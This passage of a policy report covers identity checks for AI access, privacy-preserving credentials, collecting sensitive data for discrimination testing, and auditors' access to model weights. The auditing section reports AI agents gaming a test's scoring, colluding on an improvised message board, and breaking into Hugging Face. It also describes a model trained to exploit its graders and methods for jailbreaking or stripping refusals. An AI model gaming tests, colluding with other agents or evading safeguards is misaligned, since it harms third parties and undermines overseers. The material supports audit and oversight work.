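Persona also checks identities for LinkedIn, Roblox and the scooter company Lime, so a single data theft could affect people who have never used a chatbot. Some users distrust Persona because Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, backs both it and Anthropic, but they can't choose another company to check their documents. As with face registries, though, using several vendors would mean more disclosures.

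### Who gets shut out

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse digital IDs, including mobile driver's licences, possibly because forged images are easy to make and their checks depend on examining a physical card. This is unfortunate for privacy, since a mobile licence can release only the details requested.

OpenAI's staff also cannot override a failed check. In the forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer reports submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system found a mismatch and locked, and did not let the developer try again with a passport in the English name. In another post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had belonged to the cybersecurity programme since April reports opening a new account on OpenAI's advice and passing Persona's check, but still not getting access. OpenAI's rule of one account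 per person might explain the refusal.

Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but they do show that strict checks can harm honest users. Letting staff overrule the software to help these users could create another collection of passports like Discord's.

People who fail or refuse a check can also use a different model. Forrester predicted that some would switch to other companies or run a model on their own computer. People can run an open-weight model themselves because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can then ask them for ID.

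Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. In tests after the June order, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift its controls. But if the result is right, an ID check on Fable 5 would have exposed many people's documents while barely hindering an attacker who wanted that kind of help.

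The case for identity checks is stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic said in June that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other, so an attacker whom Anthropic refused could not get equally good help elsewhere. This will stop being true once a model without checks is as capable.

### Recognising a user without knowing their name

AI companies often need only one fact about a user to decide whether to grant access. In June 2026 Anthropic needed to know only whether each user was American. An anonymous credential could have proved this without revealing the user's name, if users had already had one. Similarly, security researchers could use a credential in which an employer or professional body confirms that they work in defence, provided AI companies agreed on which organisations to trust.

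Such a credential is much less useful for enforcing a ban. Suppose someone proves they are American and then asks for help attacking a hospital. The company closes the account, but the attacker opens another and sends a new proof of nationality. The company can't tell that both proofs came from the same person.

A pseudonymous identity solves this by giving the company a permanent code instead of a name, with a different code for each website. The proposed personhood credentials work this way. OpenAI could ban a code, limit it to one account or cap its total queries without learning whose it was. This would stop most banned users from returning and slow down mass copying, provided nobody could get a second credential.

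Persona could offer a simpler version with ordinary software. It could compute a code from each person's ID number and a secret key, with a different key for each client. Anthropic would receive the code and a statement that the person had passed, but could no longer look at the passports. If the code were computed without a key, Anthropic could work out a nine-digit ID number by trying all billion possibilities. Persona would still know who used which AI company, and would need a way to recognise people after they renewed their passports.

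With either version, the company still wouldn't know whom to report to the police. An escrowed identity adds a sealed name that someone else can open if necessary. It could work as follows:

1. The user shows an ID to an issuer, which signs a credential containing their name.
2. The user's phone encrypts the name so that only an escrow agent, such as a body appointed by a court, can read it.
3. The phone sends the encrypted name to the AI company with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the name in the credential. Without this proof, the user could seal a false name.
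4. The company stores the encrypted name with the account but cannot read it.
5. If the company finds serious misuse, it sends the encrypted name and its evidence to the agent, who decrypts the name only if the evidence meets an agreed standard.

If a million people enrolled and the agent opened 50 names, the company would learn 50 names instead of a million. A thief who copied the company's database would get no names. To guard against a dishonest agent, three organisations could each hold part of the key, and any two could open a name together. This would not stop a government that could compel two of them, so escrow protects people better against thieves and curious staff than against the state. Opening a name would take time, but the company could suspend a dangerous account immediately without knowing whose it was.

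According to PPC Land, when Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company separates the content from the user's ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. Because Anthropic controls both steps, users have to trust it not to reconnect them for other purposes. Giving an outside agent control over reconnection would make that harder for Anthropic to do.

Employers can also reduce how much their staff have to disclose. OpenAI may vet a large business as an organisation instead of checking each employee's ID. If OpenAI then notices suspicious activity on a bank employee's account, it can ask the bank to investigate, since the bank already knows who its employees are. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, so they have to disclose more to get the same access.

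Pseudonyms and escrow add little privacy for people who have already identified themselves. Someone who pays with their own card and pastes their CV into a conversation has told the company their name, even if the identity check conceals it.

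## Collecting race, sex or health data to test for discrimination

A lender can leave race out of its lending model and still turn down one racial group more often than another. Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of those from group B. The lender can't calculate that 15-point gap unless it knows who belongs to which group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists six free toolkits for testing fairness, including ones from Microsoft, IBM and Google, and all of them need demographic data. But race is a protected attribute, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, and applicants may not want to reveal it to a company that is deciding whether to lend to them.

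American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their race, but generally may not ask people who want a car loan or a credit card. Regulators can therefore measure racial gaps in mortgage lending directly, but have had to guess borrowers' race to measure them in other lending.

### Why leaving out race does not remove the gap

Suppose the lender's model approves 65% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south, whatever their race. If 80% of group A lives in the north but only 20% of group B does, the model will approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The rates differ even though the model doesn't use race, because an applicant's address partly indicates their race.

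Some American lenders once deliberately refused loans across whole neighbourhoods where Black people lived, a practice called redlining. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) points out that such discrimination is hard to detect without knowing people's race.

Deleting the address helps only if nothing else in the data reveals race. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on a real Dutch case, in which a government agency looked for students who lied about their address to get a larger grant. Its system used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these factors stand in for ethnicity, the agency can try to predict students' ethnicity from them, but it needs to know some students' ethnicity to check the predictions. It also needs to test the factors together, because two factors may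 reveal ethnicity only in combination.

A model may use thousands of factors, many of them slightly correlated with race. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) warns that removing all the correlated factors could make the model "virtually useless".

A gap in approval rates between racial groups does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debt. To test for it, the lender would compare applicants with similar finances. This requires more data than comparing approval rates, because the lender must match each applicant's race with their financial records.

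### Guessing race from names and addresses

The best-known way to guess race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It takes the share of people with a person's surname who belong to each group and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B, and members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant belongs to group B is then 80%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such guesses in its case against the car lender Ally, which agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million.

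Wrong guesses about which group applicants belong to can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the lender has 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B, and software labels 90% of group A and 60% of group B correctly. If the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, they halve the measured gap, because each labelled group includes members of the other. If the software instead labels people as group B mainly because they live in certain neighbourhoods, and the lender approves only 35% of people with that label, whichever group they really belong to, the measured gap nearly doubles.

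| How the lender sorts applicants | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their real group | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| By guesses whose errors are unrelated to approval | 58.5% | 51% | 7.5 points |
| By guesses that follow low-approval neighbourhoods | 62.5% | 35% | 27.5 points |

The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the lender could not work out from its error rate whether the estimate is too high or too low. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues studied this problem with real mortgage applications in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). Assigning each person to their most likely group generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended on how confident the software had to be before assigning someone. Counting people fractionally, for instance as 80% group B, tended to understate it.

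Errors in guessing who belongs to a group distort the results most when the group is small. If a group makes up 100 of 10,000 applicants, and the software correctly identifies 60 of them but also wrongly includes 2% of everyone else, it will put 258 people in the group. Fewer than a quarter of them belong there, so their approval rate is a poor estimate of the group's. Names and addresses are also little use for guessing whether someone has a disability.

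Guessing people's race avoids asking them for new information, but it still creates a list of their probable race, usually without their knowledge. A thief or a dishonest employee could misuse that list much as they could a real one.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans most uses of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a European lender can test for sex discrimination under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to test for racial discrimination. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes one reading of the ban as "preventive protection against discrimination", because an organisation can't act on a trait it doesn't know about. This protects people from an official who dislikes their religion, but not from a model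 that disadvantages members of that religion based on their addresses.

People can consent to the use of such data, but their consent often isn't valid. *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, explains that a job applicant who is asked about their ethnicity may feel they have to answer, which would usually invalidate their consent.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems for scoring people's credit. A developer could use special-category data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on six conditions:

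- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
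- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The exception left out many organisations that might want to run a test. A bank could use it for a credit model it had built itself, but not for one it had bought from a software company. The Dutch dating app Breeze could not use it either, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. Van Bekkum notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had nevertheless told Breeze to correct its matching algorithm.

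The EU widened the exception in July 2026 with its "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use any other AI system or model. The six conditions stay the same. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had advised in January that use of sensitive data should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test. A separate proposal to change the GDPR was still unfinished in October, when EU countries agreed on their negotiating position, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

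Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to test for discrimination. A company that finds a gap between groups creates evidence that victims could use against it in court, so some companies may prefer not to test. Developers of high-risk systems have less choice, because another part of the AI Act requires them to examine their data for bias.

### Whether the exception is worth the risk

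Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the question hard, and their opinion kept changing during the year they worked on it. An exception lets organisations discover unintended discrimination, and it might increase trust in AI systems. But stored data can leak, and a company could collect ethnicity data for its own purposes while claiming to check for bias. They also noted that methods for correcting bias were still immature, so a company might collect the data, find a gap and be unable to close it, having put its customers at risk for no benefit. They concluded that politicians should decide.

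The worst fears about collecting such data come from history. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these registers, along with a compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to find people to deport. They murdered about three-quarters of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians cite the thoroughness of the Dutch registers as one of several reasons for the difference. In March 1943 resistance members attacked Amsterdam's registry to destroy its records, most of which survived.

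Even population totals that name no one can be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to the city block in some places. These counts helped the army plan their removal to internment camps.

The conditions in Article 4a protect better against misuse by companies than by governments, because a future government could repeal them and an occupying army would ignore them. Deletion is the exception, since nobody can seize a list that no longer exists. A lender that tests its model and deletes the data a month later creates a much smaller danger than the Dutch registers, which were permanent and covered the whole population. The danger grows if the lender tests continuously, because it will then always have a recent list.

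The risk of not collecting the data is less dramatic but more common. If the lender in the example never measures its 15-point gap, it may keep denying loans to members of group B who should receive them, without any of them being able to prove it.

### Asking fewer people

Van Bekkum suggests testing a representative sample instead of recording every applicant's race, which the GDPR's rule against collecting unnecessary data would often favour. If the lender asked 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, about 200 would belong to group B, and the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 8 points. This is enough to show that a gap exists. But a group that makes up 1% of applicants would have about ten people in the sample, far too few to reliably detect a gap. To ask more members of small groups, the lender would first have to know who they were.

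If applicants who expect to be denied a loan are less willing to reveal their race, the sample will make the lender look fairer than it is.

### Letting a third party hold the data

Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data instead. For the lender, a simple version could work like this:

1. Each applicant tells the third party their race and gives it their application number.
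2. The lender sends the third party the application numbers and its decisions.
3. The third party matches the two lists and tells the lender what share of each group it approved.

The lender never receives anyone's race, so its loan officers can't misuse it. But *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) points out that applicants still have to disclose their race to a third party, and that attackers may steal it from there. If the third party also has to check the model, the lender must reveal the model too.

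The results can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose one report shows that the lender approved 18 of 40 applicants from group B, and the next report, after one more application, shows 18 of 41. The lender now knows the new applicant's race. The third party can prevent this by adding a random error to each count, but the error distorts the results more for small groups. An error of 10 people changes the approval rate by half a percentage point in a group of 2,000 but by 25 points in a group of 40, which would hide the gap. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* applies a related form of protection to model training and also finds trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and privacy.

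The Dutch student grant case shows that auditors can test for ethnic bias without collecting ethnicity data themselves. At first they had no such data and could only test for bias against other groups. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later gave them totals by migration background for more than 300,000 students, which showed that the system had flagged students with a non-European background more often. This added little exposure because the office already held the records, but the method depends on a state keeping this information about its whole population.

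European law makes it harder to set up a new third party to collect people's race for testing. Article 4a forbids a company from passing special-category data to anyone else, and it covers only those who develop or use AI systems. Van Bekkum thinks a developer could still receive data, perhaps anonymised, from a body that had collected it lawfully, such as a statistics office. But a new organisation would probably need another legal basis to collect the data, such as consent. A rule meant to limit exposure may therefore lead some companies to collect the data themselves.

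### Calculating with data nobody can read

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid needing a single trusted holder by splitting each person's answer between the lender and a regulator. Suppose 1 means group B and 0 means group A, and all sums wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock. For an applicant from group B, the browser picks a random number, say 37, and sends 37 to the regulator and 64 to the lender. These add up to 101, which wraps around to 1. Each number alone is completely random, so neither side learns the applicant's race.

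The two sides can still count the approved applicants from group B if both know which applicants the lender approved. Each side adds up its own numbers for those applicants, and they combine only the two totals. The random parts cancel out, leaving the count. The real system wraps around at 2⁶⁴ instead of 100, so it can handle large totals.

The full method also hides the lender's model from the regulator, so the two have to run the model jointly on hidden numbers. The method aims to satisfy a rule that sets a minimum ratio between approval rates. The lender's ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 75%, which would fail a minimum of 80%. Ratios are difficult to calculate on hidden numbers, so the method instead checks how strongly group membership is associated with the model's score.

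On a laptop, this check took less than a second for each of five real datasets, the largest with 65,536 people. Training a fair model took between one minute and nearly two hours. The models' accuracy was within 4% of that of models trained by a standard method without encryption. But these models were simple, with at most 62 input features, and the calculations would take far longer for a large neural network.

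The method performed worst on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants with seven protected attributes, one of which applied to only 10 of 4,096 people. As the team tightened the fairness requirement for all seven, the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction, which treats every group equally but is useless for making decisions. The standard method also had trouble, but only when the requirement was stricter.

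As with World ID's split iris codes, the protection fails if the holders combine their pieces, so the lender and the regulator should still delete their numbers after the test. The protection also depends on both of them following the procedure. Encryption doesn't hide what the results reveal, so publishing exact totals for a tiny group would expose people just as the third party's reports could. A lender could also pass the test and then quietly switch to another model. Kilbertus and colleagues address this by letting an applicant challenge a decision and have the regulator check it against the approved model. The section on auditing a model without handing it over describes proofs for a related problem.

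If such methods become practical, they could also affect what the law permits. Van Bekkum explains that "strictly necessary" rules out a measure when a less intrusive one would work. A lender that collected unencrypted data on race might then have to explain why it had not used encryption.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home rental company, had to deal with discrimination by its hosts. In an experiment published in 2017, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent hosts requests from invented guests. Guests with distinctively Black names were about 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. This method doesn't require any real person's data, but it would not work on the lender's model, which ignores names and would treat both invented applicants the same.

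In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse with the civil rights group Color Of Change to measure the gap among its real American guests, who can opt out. It works roughly as follows:

1. Airbnb chooses a set of guests and separates their photos and first names from their booking records.
2. It makes the booking records less distinctive, so that several guests share each combination of accepted and rejected requests.
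3. An outside partner looks at the photos and names, without the booking records, and writes down the race it thinks a host would perceive.
4. Airbnb attaches these labels to the booking records, without the guests' names, photos or account details.
5. It checks that guests with the same booking record don't all have the same label, and alters the data where necessary.

The last step matters because anonymous records can still reveal information about individuals. If every guest with three acceptances and nine rejections had the label "Black", anyone who knew that a guest had that booking history would also know their label.

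In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as white had succeeded in 94.1% of their booking attempts the previous year, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. Attempts by guests perceived as Black therefore failed nearly one and a half times as often. Airbnb responded partly by letting more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require the host's approval. The figures leave out people who had stopped trying to book because they expected hosts to reject them.

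Making the records less distinctive removes some detail, which matters little for large groups on a platform with millions of bookings but could hide a real gap or create a false one for a small group. Labellers would probably also struggle to recognise some small groups, such as Native Americans, from a photo and a first name.

For Airbnb, a guess about a guest's race can be better evidence than the guest's own answer, because hosts who discriminate act on what they perceive. This isn't true for the lender, whose model has no data on applicants' faces and disadvantages group B through where its members live. An applicant whom strangers take for a member of group A can still be denied a loan because of their address.

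## Giving auditors access to model weights

An outsider who has a lending model's decisions and the applicants' race can find a racial gap in approval rates without seeing how the model works. Other faults are harder to find from outside. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a weapon until someone finds the right phrasing, or it might behave well only when it recognises a test. Auditors who look for such faults want to examine the model's weights and the calculations it does with them. Developers are reluctant to allow this because someone might steal the weights during an audit.

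### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what auditors can do at each level of access. With black-box access, they can run standard tests, write attacks by hand, and try attacks that worked on other models. These methods reveal a problem only if the auditor sends an input that triggers it. If a model gives dangerous instructions only when a request contains a certain odd string of characters, an auditor could send a million ordinary requests without finding out.

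Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model refuses a request but assigned a 30% probability to starting its reply with "Sure". The auditor then knows that the model came close to complying, and can reword the request to raise that probability.

White-box access allows three more kinds of test. First, auditors can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Auditors can then search for harmful inputs systematically instead of guessing, and the search often finds strings of gibberish that no person would think to try.

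Auditors with access to the weights can also study the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare its replies to liberals and conservatives, and might miss the topic on which the replies differ. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot probably can't pander.

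The third kind of test is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the harmful knowledge often remains, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make it accessible again. An auditor can use fine-tuning to learn what the model could do without its safeguards.

None of these tests requires the auditor to have a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs any calculation on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their list of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

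Such an interface is hard to design because harmless-looking results can reveal weights. If an auditor learns that a neuron's activation was 2 and that its product with a weight was 0.6, the auditor can work out that the weight is 0.3. The developer therefore has to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over them. The alternative is to let auditors work with the weights in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

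Auditors may also want access to training data, source code, internal test results and other records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. These records can show why a model has a fault or whether the developer knew about it, which the weights alone may not.

### What a thief would get

The American research organisation RAND (2024) explains why weights need more protection than most company secrets. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but anyone who has the weights can skip this expense. At the time, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might infer it from the weights.

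A developer can filter requests made through its website, ban users or withdraw the model. A thief running a private copy faces none of these controls, and can remove the model's trained refusals with the same fine-tuning an auditor uses. Someone who stole the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, would bypass the vetting that limits it to trusted partners. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

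Theft of the weights would harm both the developer, which would mainly lose money, and the public, which could suffer an attack. A developer can therefore exaggerate the public danger to avoid scrutiny. The argument for secrecy does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can already audit.

### Whether an auditor could protect a copy

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop. The table lists a few of the measures its benchmark adds at each level.

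| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
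| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave the machine protects the weights because they are large. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte a second takes 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit barely affects ordinary use, since a page of text is a few kilobytes.

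An auditor's office could probably reach SL2, but SL3 would be difficult for a small nonprofit. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes guarded premises, constant break-in attempts by hired testers, a programme for detecting disloyal staff, and checks on every supplier, including the maker of the air conditioners. SL4 would be practically out of reach. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for reaching SL5, so auditors can hardly be expected to meet it now.

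A copy of the weights at an auditor's office gives attackers a second target, even if the office is fairly secure. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways that thieves get around otherwise good security. If the developer is at security level 4 (SL4) and the auditor is at SL2, a foreign intelligence agency will target the auditor. This seems a strong reason to keep the weights with the developer during an audit.

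The risk of exposing model weights is a stronger reason to restrict auditors' access than to deny it altogether. The added risk depends on how many people can already access the weights and how. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on their own laptops. If 200 employees can copy a model, letting three auditors use it through a restricted interface adds very little risk. If the developer has cut that number to 20, as some of RAND's experts recommended, adding three auditors matters more.

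Auditors on site may also learn things that no interface to the weights can protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can reveal a training method in a brief conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen. Companies face the same risk whenever an employee leaves for a competitor. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the bigger risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

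### A hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that it had deliberately trained into a model. The objective was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their known quirks. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, and did not find it.

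*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this game as evidence that access matters. The evidence is suggestive, but only one team lacked access, and that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed. This matters because a developer could let auditors search the training data without exposing the weights.

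### How much access different audits need

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They varied how much of a model's interior the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters, and ran each combination 64 times.

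A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. At the next level it received the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and at later levels the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. It never received the weights.

The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, like the lender's 15-point gap in the previous section. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. Each took only five inputs, including the person's group. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models and tested it on others, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

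Seeing the hidden layers reduced the probe's average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Making more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor can already see those outputs and mainly needs more of them.

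**Detecting manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Suppose an auditor asks whether the lender's model would approve a loan for a certain applicant from group B. The model would refuse, but the lender sends back the model's approval of a very similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and chose each substitute so that it reversed the decision with about the same confidence.

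They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect probe would score 1. When the probe had access only to the decisions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it made. An audit based on inputs and outputs would therefore have caught nothing here. According to Casper and colleagues, Google recommended this kind of audit to the EU in 2021 over direct access to source code.

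Access to the score behind each decision raised the result by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still contained details of the input that later layers had discarded. Together, these gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many manipulated answers undetected. Querying a model more than about 100 times gave no further improvement.

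Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing one answer. But the developer in their hypothetical only swapped one input for another. A developer who tampered with the activations directly might fake them more convincingly, and an auditor who relies on the developer's interface has to consider this possibility. An auditor with direct access to the weights could run the model and compare the results. Some of the techniques in the section on auditing a model without handing it over could also help.

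**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell whether a model's reply was a lie. It learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts in which the model had judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under hidden instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement.

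Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, the first one made available to the probe. Adding it raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the most transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. The approximate scores below compare adding the first layer with adding more data.

| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
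|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues describe an exchange rate between these resources. They look for combinations that give equally good audits. If a probe that uses few queries and one hidden layer works as well as one that uses many queries and no hidden layers, the auditor can accept more queries in place of the layer. This could help in negotiations, since a developer that refuses to show its model's activations might still allow more queries.

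How well extra data can make up for less access varies greatly between tasks. For the fairness gap, auditors lost little by giving up access to the hidden layers. For manipulated answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the decisions. In lie detection, having 30 times as many transcripts almost made up for losing access to one hidden layer, on average. With Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

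The benefit an auditor gets from fuller access to one language model may not match the benefit for another. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. An auditor can't measure the benefit for a secret model without first getting the access under negotiation.

The lie detectors also worked much less well on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, models changed their usual answer under pressure from a user with harmful aims, and the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. More training transcripts often made results on the new kinds of lie slightly worse, and so did more access for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise that someone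 had told the model to lie, which would not help with a model that lies without being told to.

The high scores in the table are little evidence of whether an auditor could catch a scheming model, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. They also don't show how much auditors gain from having the weights, because Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or gradient-based attacks. The scores are not an upper limit on what auditors could achieve either, since a better probe might do more with the same resources.

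Trading access for data also creates a problem when the data describes real people. The extra queries in these experiments used invented people or public transcripts, but to test a lender's model on real applicants, an auditor would need more records of their race and finances. The trade would then reduce the developer's exposure by increasing that of the applicants, who have no say in it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

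In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms on which they worked.

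The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a message board they improvised in a software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, since many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Black-box access could hardly have revealed this. The investigators reconstructed it from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

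The investigators did this without access to weights. They could not even send questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This protected the model, but it also kept the investigators from testing how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

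The data improved between visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this left gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have had to base their published conclusions on a much less representative selection.

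OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, which asked whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was reasonable, though it might shift some of the blame away from the model. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of causes and remedies could take weeks or months.

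METR could describe the general terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. Competitors can train models on such reasoning, so OpenAI had a plausible commercial motive for the limit.

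METR's report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't see what was removed, and METR would risk its reputation by making the statement falsely. One commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, still called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

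### The cost to independence

Working inside a company reduces the risk of a leak but gives the company more influence over the auditor. The company decides who comes in, what they see and whether they may return. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the many long transcripts. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that the AI agents it used for analysis made errors, and it could check only some of their work.

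METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its main conclusions. This pressure would be stronger on an auditor that needed the company's fees or feared losing its access to a rival auditor with friendlier staff.

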